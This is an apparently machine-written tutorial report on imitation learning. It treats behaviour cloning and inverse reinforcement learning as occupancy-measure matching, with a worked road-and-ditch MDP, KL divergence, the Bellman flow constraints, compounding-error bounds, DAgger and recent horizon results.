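# Imitation learning as occupancy-measure matching, and cloned policies as a starting point for reinforcement learning

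## Learning from demonstrations: the setting and a small example

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a language model, learns a task from recordings of another agent doing it. The recordings are called demonstrations, and the other agent is called the expert, whether or not it does the task well. The expert can be a person steering a robot with a joystick, a scripted controller, or a slow planning program. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe the aim as approximating the rule by which the expert acts, and add that an imitator is not generally supposed to outdo its expert.

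People often turn to demonstrations because they cannot write down what they want. In reinforcement learning, the main alternative, an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward, which somebody has to supply. A good driver balances speed, comfort and distance from other cars, and it may be hard to write a reward that fixes the trade-off exactly, as Abbeel and Ng observe in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Other tasks, such as winning at Go, have a clear reward that a beginner almost never earns. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the example of AlphaGo, whose developers used human games to get the program started. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, counts imitation as a core component in training large robot models, often in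 combination with reinforcement learning.

The two standard ways to learn from demonstrations are behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions, and inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain them. Both amount to matching how often the expert visits each state and what it does there, a count called the occupancy measure. A cloned policy also contains a reward.

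### The Markov decision process

The standard model of decisions that unfold over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has these ingredients:

- a set of states s, each a full description of the situation at one time step;
- a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward r(s,a), a number that the agent receives for taking action a in state s;
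- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives;
- a starting state, or a distribution over starting states.

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Observations from real sensors often violate it. For instance, a single camera frame does not show how fast the car ahead is moving. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) mentions the common fix of giving the agent several recent observations at once.

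Text generation can be described in the same way. In Sun and van der Schaar's version, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. The transitions are therefore known exactly, and only the reward is missing.

### A road and a ditch

The running example is a very small MDP. A car starts on a road, where it can *keep* to stay on the road or *swerve* into the ditch. In the ditch, it can *stay* or *climb* back to the road. The environment is deterministic. The discount factor is γ = 0.9, and the true reward is 1 for every step on the road and 0 for every step in the ditch.

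| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| road | keep | road | 1 |
| road | swerve | ditch | 1 |
| ditch | stay | ditch | 0 |
| ditch | climb | road | 0 |

The reward depends on where the car is when it acts, so a car that swerves still receives 1 for that step and starts losing reward only at the next. The expert always chooses keep, so every demonstration, however long, just repeats the pair (road, keep) and never includes the ditch.

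A real system had this same gap in its data. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built a small neural network that steered a van from camera images. The version in his *ALVINN* (1988) learned from simulated roads. A later version learned from a human driver's steering in about five minutes. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau noted that a person who drives down the middle of the road never shows the network how to get back there. He therefore shifted each camera image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right, and corrected the steering direction to match. This created the missing demonstrations, but it required knowing the right steering direction for each shifted image. Without some such remedy, small copying mistakes can lead to unfamiliar states and grow there, a problem called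 compounding error.

### Policies, returns and values

A policy π is a rule for acting: π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a reward of 1 at every step the sum is 1/(1 − γ), so the expert's return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

The value function V^π(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in s and follows π. The Q-function Q^π(s,a) is the expected return when the agent starts in s, takes action a regardless of what π recommends, and follows π from then on. The two determine each other:

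Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′)

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q^π(s,a)

Substituting the first line into the second gives the Bellman equation, which is one linear equation per state. The advantage A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s) measures how much better action a is than the policy's average behaviour in s, so it averages to zero over the policy's actions in s.

Suppose a policy picks each available action with probability ½. From either state, the car is then equally likely to be on the road or in the ditch next. If m is the average of V(road) and V(ditch), then V(road) = 1 + 0.9m and V(ditch) = 0.9m. Averaging these gives m = 0.5 + 0.9m, so m = 5, V(road) = 5.5 and V(ditch) = 4.5. The next table compares this policy with two that always keep on the road and differ only in how they act in the ditch.

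| Policy | V(road) | V(ditch) | Q(road, swerve) | A(road, swerve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep; climb | 10 | 9 | 9.1 | −0.9 |
| keep; stay | 10 | 0 | 1 | −9 |
| each action with probability ½ | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.05 | −0.45 |

Both always-keep policies agree with every demonstration, so they can't be told apart from the expert's data, and both earn the expert's return of 10. If the car climbs out of the ditch, a single swerve lowers the return by 0.9, which is one lost step of reward, discounted once. If it never leaves the ditch, the same swerve lowers the return by 9. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state, so here it must keep and climb.

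### What the learner has, and two ways to use it

The learner receives the demonstrations but not the reward. Sun and van der Schaar write this problem as MDP\R, an MDP without its reward function. For many purposes, the learner can treat the demonstrations as an unordered collection of state-action pairs. Each pair records the action the expert took but not the probability of choosing each action, so if the expert's policy is stochastic, the learner has to estimate those probabilities from frequencies.

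Settings differ in what else the learner can use. Sometimes it can act in the environment, or in a simulator of it, and observe where its actions lead. Occasionally it can also ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches. In the offline setting, it has only the dataset. In the example, an offline learner has no evidence that climbing leads back to the road. A learner with a simulator can find this out in two steps, though it still gets no reward to mark the ditch as bad.

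Behaviour cloning treats the pairs as an ordinary supervised learning problem, with the state as input and the expert's action as the label. When the set of actions is finite, training maximises the average log-probability of the expert's actions,

(1/M) Σᵢ ln π(aᵢ|sᵢ),

over the M pairs in the data. For continuous actions such as steering angles, Santana gives the squared distance between the predicted action and the expert's as a common loss. The method needs no simulator, no reward and no further help from the expert, which is most of its appeal. On the road the clone learns to keep. What it does in the ditch depends on how the fitted model happens to behave on an input that was never in its training data.

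Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer why the expert acts as it does. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed this as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximise that reward, possibly under conditions the expert never faced. A learner that had inferred "road good, ditch bad", and could try out actions, would discover climbing by itself. But many rewards can explain the same behaviour, a problem Ng and Russell call degeneracy. An expert who always keeps is optimal if the reward on the road is 1 or 7, and also if the reward is 0 everywhere, since then every policy is equally good.

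### Entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence

Both approaches need a measure of how spread out a policy's choices are, and a measure of how far apart two policies are.

Start with the surprise of an outcome, −ln p, which is small when the probability p is close to 1 and large when p is close to 0. Entropy is the average surprise:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose a careless driver keeps with probability 0.9 and swerves with probability 0.1. The entropy of this choice is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.325. A driver who chooses by tossing a fair coin has entropy ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the maximum for two outcomes. The expert, who always keeps, has entropy 0.

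The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Santana reads it as the information lost when q stands in for p. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping the arguments changes the answer. With p for the careless driver and q for the coin-tosser,

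KL(p‖q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368

KL(q‖p) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.511

This report follows the convention in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026), where KL(p‖q) is the forward divergence and KL(q‖p) is the reverse when p is a fixed target and q is the distribution that a learner adjusts. The forward divergence averages over choices drawn from p, and the reverse averages over choices drawn from q.

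The gap between 0.368 and 0.511 hardly matters, but a divergence can become infinite when one policy gives zero probability to an action the other takes. Suppose the target is the expert, who never swerves, and the learner swerves one time in ten. The forward divergence is ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105, and the reverse divergence is infinite because the learner sometimes takes an action that has probability zero under the target. If instead the target swerves one time in ten and the learner never does, the forward divergence is infinite and the reverse is 0.105.

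*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) states as a rule that the forward divergence places no penalty on probability that the model assigns where the data have none. That is true of the individual terms in the sum, but probabilities have to add up to one. The learner's probability of 0.1 for swerving reduces its probability for keeping by the same amount, and that reduction produces the divergence of 0.105. The forward divergence therefore indirectly penalizes actions that the expert never takes, but much less than the reverse divergence does.

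Behaviour cloning minimises the forward divergence, because it averages over the expert's actions. The penalties that keep a learner near a reference policy during reinforcement learning are usually reverse divergences, because they average over the learner's own actions.

A small divergence keeps individual probabilities close. By Pinsker's inequality, no outcome's probability can differ between p and q by more than √(KL/2). For the two drivers, the forward divergence gives a limit of 0.43, and the true difference is 0.4. A small reverse divergence gives the same kind of bound, although *TMPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning diffusion models, presents this as a guarantee that the reverse direction cannot offer. Both directions work because the difference between two probabilities is the same size whichever comes first.

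If the learner can represent the target exactly, both directions of the divergence have the same minimum, at q = p. The choice between them matters more when it cannot. Suppose the expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, but the learner can only represent a single bell curve over steering angles. Minimising the forward divergence centres the curve between the two sides and widens it to cover both, so this direction is usually called "mode-covering". Minimising the reverse divergence places the curve over one side and leaves the other uncovered ("mode-seeking"), if the two are far enough apart. A clone trained with the squared-error loss predicts the average of the expert's two steering angles, so it drives straight at the obstacle.

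## Occupancy measures and the policies that produce them

The occupancy measure reduces everything an agent does over a long run to one number per state-action pair. The number is the expected discounted count of how often the agent is in that state and takes that action:

ρ(s,a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)] = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The indicator 1(·) equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a visit at time step t adds γᵗ to the count. Summing ρ(s,a) over actions gives the state occupancy ρ(s). Every policy so far has been stationary, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current state. Such a policy splits the visits to each state among the actions in fixed proportions, so ρ(s,a) = ρ(s)π(a|s).

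Time step t contributes γᵗ in total, so the entries of ρ add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the road example. Multiplying them by 1 − γ gives the normalised occupancy measure, which adds up to one. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) interprets it as a probability. If a time step t is chosen at random with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, the normalised occupancy of a state-action pair is the probability that the agent is in that state and takes that action at that step. Both conventions are common, so formulas from different papers can differ by a factor of 1 − γ. The numbers below are unnormalised, and the car starts on the road.

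| Policy | (road, keep) | (road, swerve) | (ditch, stay) | (ditch, climb) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep; climb | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| keep; stay | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| swerve; stay | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| swerve; climb | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 5.26 |
| each action with probability ½ | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 5.5 |

In the last row, the car is on the road at step 0 and is there with probability ½ at each later step, so ρ(road) = 1 + ½ × 9 = 5.5. Each of the two actions accounts for half of this.

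### Return is linear in the occupancy measure

The agent collects r(s,a) once per visit to the pair (s,a), so grouping the rewards by pair instead of by time gives

expected return = Σₜ γᵗ E[r(sₜ,aₜ)] = Σ_{s,a} ρ(s,a) r(s,a).

The last column of the table is therefore the sum of the two road columns. The formula also shows why ρ might matter to somebody who doesn't know the reward. If the entries of two occupancy measures differ by ε in total, the two returns differ by at most ε times the largest absolute reward, whatever the reward is. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives this guarantee as one reason why most imitation algorithms try to match the expert's occupancy measure.

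Return is not linear in the policy. Suppose a car stays on the road with probability p at each step, and otherwise swerves into a ditch and remains there. With a reward of 1 for each step on the road and a discount factor of 0.9, its return is 1/(1 − 0.9p), which is 1 at p = 0, about 1.82 at p = ½ and 10 at p = 1. Most of the gain comes as p approaches 1, because even a small chance of swerving at each step adds up over many steps.

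*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) shows that the occupancy measure is in general a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. When two policies differ in only one state, changing one into the other at a constant rate moves ρ along a straight line, but at an uneven speed. In the example, raising p from 0 to 1/2 moves ρ only one eleventh of the way along the line.

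### Conservation of visits

Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure. A car cannot spend time in the ditch without having got there somehow. Each visit to a state is either a start there or an arrival from somewhere else one step earlier, and an arrival counts for γ times as much as the visit it came from. Writing μ(s) for the probability of starting in s,

Σ_a ρ(s,a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′) for every state s.

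These equations, together with ρ(s,a) ≥ 0, are the Bellman flow constraints. *SPOT* (2025), a paper on learning decision trees for MDPs, interprets the left side as the flow out of a state and the right side as the flow into it. The discount removes some of the flow at every step, and the starting distribution replaces it. Adding the equations over all states gives total = 1 + γ × total, so the constraints already imply that the total is 1/(1 − γ).

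For the car there are two equations:

- road: ρ(road,keep) + ρ(road,swerve) = 1 + 0.9[ρ(road,keep) + ρ(ditch,climb)]
- ditch: ρ(ditch,stay) + ρ(ditch,climb) = 0.9[ρ(road,swerve) + ρ(ditch,stay)]

The coin-tossing policy's occupancy measure satisfies both constraints, since 5.5 = 1 + 0.9 × 5 and 4.5 = 0.9 × 5. The constraints include neither the reward nor the policy.

### From visits back to a policy

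The flow constraints turn out to be sufficient as well as necessary. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, prove this as their Theorem 2. If non-negative numbers x(s,a) satisfy the flow constraints, then x is the occupancy measure of the stationary policy

π(a|s) = x(s,a) / Σ_{a′} x(s,a′).

The formula is what anybody would try: of all the visits to s, take the share in which the agent chose a. What needs proof is that running this policy really reproduces x. The argument goes through a stricter set of equations, one for each state-action pair, with the policy π held fixed:

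x(s,a) = π(a|s) [μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′)]

**The occupancy measure of π solves these equations.** We can split the sum that defines ρ(s,a) into step 0 and the later steps. Step 0 contributes π(a|s)μ(s). At each later step, the agent arrives in s from some pair (s′,a′) with probability P(s|s′,a′), then chooses a with probability π(a|s). Shifting the time index by one takes out a factor of γ and leaves ρ(s′,a′) inside the sum over (s′,a′).

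**Nothing else solves them.** Suppose there were two solutions, and let d be their difference. The starting term cancels, so d(s,a) = γπ(a|s) Σ P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′). Take absolute values and add over all pairs (s,a). For each (s′,a′), the probabilities π(a|s)P(s|s′,a′) add up to one, which gives Σ|d| ≤ γ Σ|d|. Since γ is below 1, this forces d = 0. (Syed and colleagues get the same conclusion from a standard fact about diagonally dominant matrices.)

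**Any x that satisfies the flow constraints is the occupancy measure of the policy π defined from it.** By the definition of π, x(s,a) = π(a|s) Σ_{a′} x(s,a′). By the flow constraint, this sum equals the bracketed term, so x solves the equations for π. The occupancy measure of π is the only solution to those equations, so x is that measure.

In the other direction, adding the stricter equations over actions gives back the flow constraints, so every stationary policy's occupancy measure satisfies them.

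An approximate version of the theorem helps when a numerical solver returns a slightly infeasible vector. *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2022) bounds the total gap between an arbitrary vector and the occupancy measure of the policy computed from it. For a non-negative vector, the gap is at most the total violation of the flow constraints divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9 and a total violation of 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1.

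### How far "one-to-one" holds

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, cite the theorem for a one-to-one correspondence between policies and occupancy measures, and say that the policy in the formula is the only one with that occupancy measure. The first two rows of the table are a counterexample. The expert's entire occupancy mass of 10 is on (road, keep). In the ditch the formula gives 0/0 for both actions, and any choice there reproduces the same ρ, because the proof requires only that x(s,a) = π(a|s) × 0 at that state, which is zero for every π. The policies "keep; climb" and "keep; stay", and every policy in between, therefore share one occupancy measure, even though the values of the first two in the ditch are 9 and 0 respectively.

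Syed and colleagues also state that a policy with occupancy measure x must satisfy the formula, but their proof divides by the flow into each state without excluding the case where that flow is zero. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) gives the correct version: two policies with equal occupancy measures visit the same states and agree in all of them.

Other authors deal with the gap in different ways. *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) assumes that the policy visits every state, and permits arbitrary actions in any state it doesn't visit. Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, treat policies that differ only in unreachable situations as equivalent, and pick one representative of each class by fixing an arbitrary default action in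 those situations. Occupancy measures then correspond one-to-one with classes of policies rather than with individual policies.

A different starting distribution can also give the two policies different occupancy measures. If the car starts in the ditch one time in a hundred, "keep; climb" puts 0.01 on (ditch, climb) and 9.99 on (road, keep), while "keep; stay" puts 0.1 on (ditch, stay) and 9.9 on (road, keep). If the expert's starting states covered every situation, ρ would fully determine the policy, but few real datasets come close to that.

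The exception for unvisited states does not affect the expected return from the given start, since those states contribute nothing to it. Ho and Ermon's objectives also depend on the policy only through ρ, so their argument does not need uniqueness. The exception matters when something takes the agent off the expert's path, which a clone's own mistakes or another player can do. Bergerault and colleagues show that in a game with several agents, a learned policy can match the experts' occupancy measure exactly and still be badly exploitable, because an opponent can change its behaviour and steer play into states that the demonstrations never reached. The possible loss grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), the worst possible rate.

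### The polytope and the linear programme

The flow constraints are a finite set of linear equations and inequalities, and the solutions are bounded because their total is fixed. The set of occupancy measures is therefore a convex polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon. Convex means that any weighted average of two occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure.

The car's occupancy measure has four unknowns and two equations, so the possible measures form a flat figure, in this case a triangle. Its corners are the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. Müller and Montúfar describe this as a known property of MDPs in general. There are four deterministic policies but only three corners, because "keep; climb" and "keep; stay" have the same occupancy measure. The policies form a square, with the probability of keeping on one axis and the probability of climbing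 on the other. The map from policies to occupancy measures sends the whole side where the car always keeps to a single corner of the triangle.

Since return is linear in ρ, we can find the best policy by solving a linear programme that maximises Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a) over all ρ that satisfy the flow constraints. Müller and Montúfar trace this formulation back to the early 1960s. Its dual is a linear programme whose unknowns are the state values. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at one or more corners, so some deterministic policy is always optimal. In this example, the returns at the corners are 10, 5.26 and 1.

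The optimal corner specifies staying on the road but gives no action for the ditch. The programme therefore maximises the return from the given start, which is a weaker requirement than maximising the value of every state. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) gives the remedy, which is a starting distribution that puts some probability on every state. With a one-in-a-hundred chance of starting in the ditch, climbing out gives a return of 9.99 and staying there gives 9.9, so the optimal solution includes climbing out.

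Working with ρ also makes it easy to add requirements. A rule such as "no more than two discounted visits to the ditch" is one more linear inequality. It also helps with matching an expert. Kamoutsi and colleagues minimise a distance between the features that the learner and the expert visit, and note that the problem is convex in ρ but non-convex in π. However, the programme has one unknown for every state-action pair, which is far too many for a robot with a camera.

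### Turning a mixture into one policy

A mixed policy picks one of several stationary policies at the start, choosing policy j with probability λⱼ, and follows it from then on. In apprenticeship learning, the learner tries to do at least as well as an expert without knowing the reward. Syed and colleagues cared about mixed policies because earlier algorithms for this problem returned them, and a single stationary policy is easier to describe and understand.

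Their Theorem 3 does the conversion. The occupancy measure of the mixture is the average Σⱼ λⱼρⱼ. Each ρⱼ satisfies the flow constraints, the constraints are linear, and so the average satisfies them too. By Theorem 2 it belongs to the stationary policy

π̂(a|s) = Σⱼ λⱼ ρⱼ(s,a) / Σⱼ λⱼ ρⱼ(s),

which earns the same expected return as the mixture. This is an average of the original action probabilities, but it weights each policy by how often that policy visits the state. Plain averaging of action probabilities gives something else.

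Suppose a driver tosses a coin once at the start. If it lands heads, the car always keeps, and if it lands tails, the car swerves at once and stays in the ditch. Averaging those two rows of the table gives 5 on (road, keep), 0.5 on (road, swerve) and 4.5 on (ditch, stay), with a return of 5.5. The equivalent stationary policy keeps with probability 5/5.5 = 10/11, because the always-keep policy accounts for ten discounted road visits and the swerving policy for one. Its return under the return formula is also 1/(1 − 0.9 × 10/11) = 5.5. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities instead gives a policy that keeps with probability ½ and has a return of only 1.82.

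The conversion depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.5, the always-keep policy's discounted visits to the road total only 2, and the equivalent probability of keeping drops to 2/3.

Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, extend the result beyond mixtures. With a discount factor below 1, for any policy, even one that uses the whole history of the episode, some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure. The same formula gives this stationary policy, again except in unvisited states. A single memoryless policy can therefore exactly reproduce the occupancy measure of demonstrations from a person with habits and a memory, or from several people with different styles.

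### What the counts leave out

The state occupancy ρ(s) carries less information than ρ(s,a), so matching it alone does not guarantee equal returns when the reward depends on actions. The coin-tossing policy in the table and the policy that keeps with probability 10/11 both have a state occupancy of 5.5 on the road and 4.5 in the ditch, but the first makes 2.75 discounted swerves and the second only 0.5. Their returns are the same under the reward used so far, but a reward that penalised swerves for tyre wear would give them different returns.

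The distribution over transitions counts triples, ρ(s,a,s′) = ρ(s,a)P(s′|s,a). *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) defines all three counts as long-run shares of time instead of discounted sums, and uses the fact that the triples determine the transition probabilities as well as the policy. If expert and learner act in the same environment, the triples add no information beyond ρ(s,a). They do add information if the dynamics differ, for example if the learner is a robot with weaker motors than the one in the demonstrations.

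The occupancy measure ρ also doesn't determine the distribution over whole trajectories. The driver who tosses one coin at the start stays on the road forever with probability ½. The equivalent stationary policy may swerve at every step, and has less than a 1% chance of still being on the road after 50 steps. Both have the same occupancy measure and expected return. The driver's return is either 10 or 1, with a variance of 20.25, while the stationary policy's return has a variance of about 7.7.

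An occupancy measure also doesn't record the order of events. Suppose two guards each check either the left door or the right door every minute. The first guard tosses a coin to choose the first door and then alternates, while the second tosses a coin every time. Both have an occupancy of 5 for each door, but only the first is certain never to check the same door twice in a row.

Lazzati and Metelli give a three-step example in which two policies have the same occupancy measure but different risk. The agent first moves to a state with reward 1 or a state with reward 0, with equal probability. Both lead to the same final state, where the agent can take a reward of 1 or decline it. The expert takes the final reward only if it got nothing earlier, so its return is always 1. A memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure takes the final reward half the time. Its return averages 1, but it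 is 0 in a quarter of runs and 2 in another quarter. No memoryless policy can reproduce the expert's behavior, because the final state is the same on both paths.

Matching occupancy measures preserves every objective that is a sum of rewards for individual state-action pairs, but in general it doesn't preserve others. These include the variance of the return, the average over the worst few percent of runs, the chance that a run ever ends in the ditch, and any rule about doing one thing before another. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds objectives about how evenly a single run covers the states. A policy that covers them well on average over many runs can do much worse in the one run it gets when deployed.

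The usual remedy is to add the missing history to the state. *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria* (2016) does this, which lets occupancy measures also handle the average over the worst outcomes. Lazzati and Metelli let the policy see the reward collected so far and prove that this is enough to reproduce the expert's whole distribution of returns. Their construction needs the expert's reward function, which an imitator usually doesn't have.

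## Behaviour cloning: what it matches and what it leaves open

The log loss is behaviour cloning's log-probability objective with its sign reversed, so the clone minimises it. With n demonstrations of H steps each, it is

L(π) = −(1/nH) Σᵢ Σₜ ln π(aₜⁱ|sₜⁱ),

where i runs over demonstrations and t over time steps. The transition probabilities do not appear in it. Even so, a clone with a low enough loss reproduces whole demonstrations as well as single actions.

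To see why, write out the probability that a policy π produces a trajectory τ:

P_π(τ) = μ(s₀) π(a₀|s₀) P(s₁|s₀,a₀) π(a₁|s₁) P(s₂|s₁,a₁) …

The expert acts in the same environment, so its probability for τ contains the same factors μ and P. They cancel in the ratio, which leaves

ln [P_E(τ)/P_π(τ)] = Σₜ ln [π_E(aₜ|sₜ)/π(aₜ|sₜ)].

Averaging this over the expert's trajectories gives the forward KL divergence between the two trajectory distributions:

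KL(P_E‖P_π) = Σₜ E_E[KL(π_E(·|sₜ) ‖ π(·|sₜ))]

The right side is H times the expected log loss, minus the entropy of the expert's choices. The learner can't change that entropy, so minimising the log loss minimises the forward divergence between whole trajectories. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) treat log-loss cloning as maximum likelihood estimation of the expert's trajectory distribution in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. If the divergence reaches zero, the clone also has the expert's occupancy measure, but difficulties arise when the divergence is small and not zero.

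### The missing state term

Let d be the normalised occupancy measure, so that d(s,a) = d(s)π(a|s). The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the divergence between the expert's occupancy measure and the clone's splits in two:

KL(d_E(s,a) ‖ d_π(s,a)) = KL(d_E(s) ‖ d_π(s)) + Σ_s d_E(s) KL(π_E(·|s) ‖ π(·|s))

The state term compares how much time the two policies spend in each state, and the action term compares the actions they choose, averaged over the expert's states. The action term is the cloning loss, apart from the expert's entropy and the discount weighting, which most implementations leave out. The loss does not include the state term. Computing that term would require the transition probabilities and the clone's behaviour in states that the demonstrations never reach.

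In the road example, suppose imperfect training produces a clone that swerves 5% of the time and climbs out of the ditch with probability c, where c is 0, 0.5 or 1. If x is the discounted time on the road, the flow constraint is x = 1 + 0.9[0.95x + c(10 − x)], which gives x = (1 + 9c)/(0.145 + 0.9c).

| Probability of climbing | Training loss (action term) | State term | Discounted time on the road |
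|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.372 | 6.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.051 | 0.079 | 9.24 |
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.044 | 9.57 |

The training loss is −ln 0.95 in every row, because the expert never leaves the road. The return equals the time spent on the road, which is 10 for the expert. More demonstrations from this expert could reduce only the swerving.

The action term bounds the state term from above. The distribution of the state-action pair at a randomly chosen step is d, so if the episode ends at that step, d is the distribution of its last pair. The KL divergence between two distributions over last pairs can't exceed the divergence between the distributions over the full episodes that contain them, which for these random-length episodes is the action term divided by 1 − γ. The state term is therefore at most γ/(1 − γ) times the action term. Here the bound is 9 × 0.051 = 0.46, and the state term for the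 clone that never climbs is fairly close to it, at 0.37. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 99.

### The horizon-squared argument

Most of the theory uses episodes of fixed length H, called the horizon, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. (In discounted problems, 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of H.) Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave the classical account of compounding error in 2010. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, summarise the reasoning roughly as follows:

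1. In the expert's states, the clone picks a wrong action with probability ε.
2. Until its first mistake, the clone is in states that the expert would also have reached, so ε still applies. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1).
3. After that, the clone may be in a state it has no data for. In the worst case it earns nothing more and loses H − t + 1 steps of reward.
4. Adding up over t gives an expected loss of at most εH(H + 1)/2, so the loss grows with εH² until it reaches the maximum of H.

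With ε = 0.001, the worst-case loss is 4.9 over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples it. If each mistake lost the policy only one step of reward, the loss would double, from 0.1 to 0.2.

Rajaraman and colleagues show that, in an MDP with |S| states, a clone trained on N demonstrations of a deterministic expert has an error rate ε of about |S|/N, which gives a loss of about |S|H²/N. For a stochastic expert, copying the observed action frequencies gives the same loss up to a factor of log N.

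The H² can come from the problem itself rather than from a defect of cloning, though Ross and Bagnell's example doesn't show this. It assumes that the learner makes mistakes at rate ε, and Rajaraman and colleagues point out that actual behaviour cloning would solve the example perfectly after a single demonstration. They construct a harder problem in which every learner loses at least about |S|H²/N, even one that can act in the environment for N episodes and ask the expert what to do. Some states are so rare that the learner probably never meets them in training. When one turns up later, the learner has to guess, and if it guesses wrong it loses the reward for the rest of the episode.

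Knowing the transition probabilities helps. Rajaraman and colleagues' MIMIC-MD algorithm copies the expert in every state that appears in the demonstrations. In the other states, it uses the known transitions to choose actions that bring the learner's state visits close to the expert's recorded ones. For a deterministic expert, this lowers the loss to at most about |S|H^(3/2)/N. Using information about the state term, which cloning leaves out, therefore reduces the loss by at least a factor of √H.

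### Asking the expert

In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The learner runs its current policy and records the states it reaches. The expert labels each state with the action it would have taken there. The learner adds the labelled states to its dataset, fits a new policy and repeats the process. Its training data therefore come from states the learner itself visits.

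A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, shows why this matters:

expert's return − clone's return = Σ_s ρ_π(s) Σ_a π(a|s) [−A^E(s,a)]

Here A^E is the advantage under the expert's policy, and the sum weights each state by the clone's own visits. If the expert would climb out of the ditch after landing there, a swerve has an advantage of −0.9, as does each step of staying in the ditch. The clone that never climbs loses 6.90 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.31 through swerving and 3.10 × 0.9 = 2.79 through staying, which together make up the full gap of 3.10. Ninety percent of the loss therefore comes from a state missing from the training data. Under DAgger, this clone would slide into the ditch after about 20 steps, and the expert would label the state "climb". Learning that one label would raise the return from 6.90 to 9.57.

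Foster and colleagues show that, for a deterministic expert, DAgger's loss is at most about μH ln|Π|/n. |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and μ is the recoverability parameter, the largest loss a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. If μ stays constant as H grows, the loss is linear in the horizon. If one mistake can ruin an episode, μ is of order H and the loss is quadratic again, as in the construction by Rajaraman and colleagues. In the road example, μ is 0.9 if the expert would climb and 9 if it would stay.

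The drawback is that an expert has to supply labels during training. Foster and colleagues note that this access can be costly or infeasible, and that offline cloning remains the dominant practice.

### Linear growth without queries

For more than a decade, then, theory suggested a clear ranking: offline cloning was quadratic in the horizon, while DAgger was linear on recoverable tasks. Foster and colleagues showed that the gap is smaller than this. They assume that the expert is deterministic, that the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy (the class is "realisable"), and that the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R. With probability at least 1 − δ, log-loss cloning then satisfies

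expert's return − clone's return ≤ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n.

The horizon H does not appear explicitly in the bound. With rewards of up to 1 per step, R equals H, so the loss grows linearly in H, as long as |Π| does not also grow with H.

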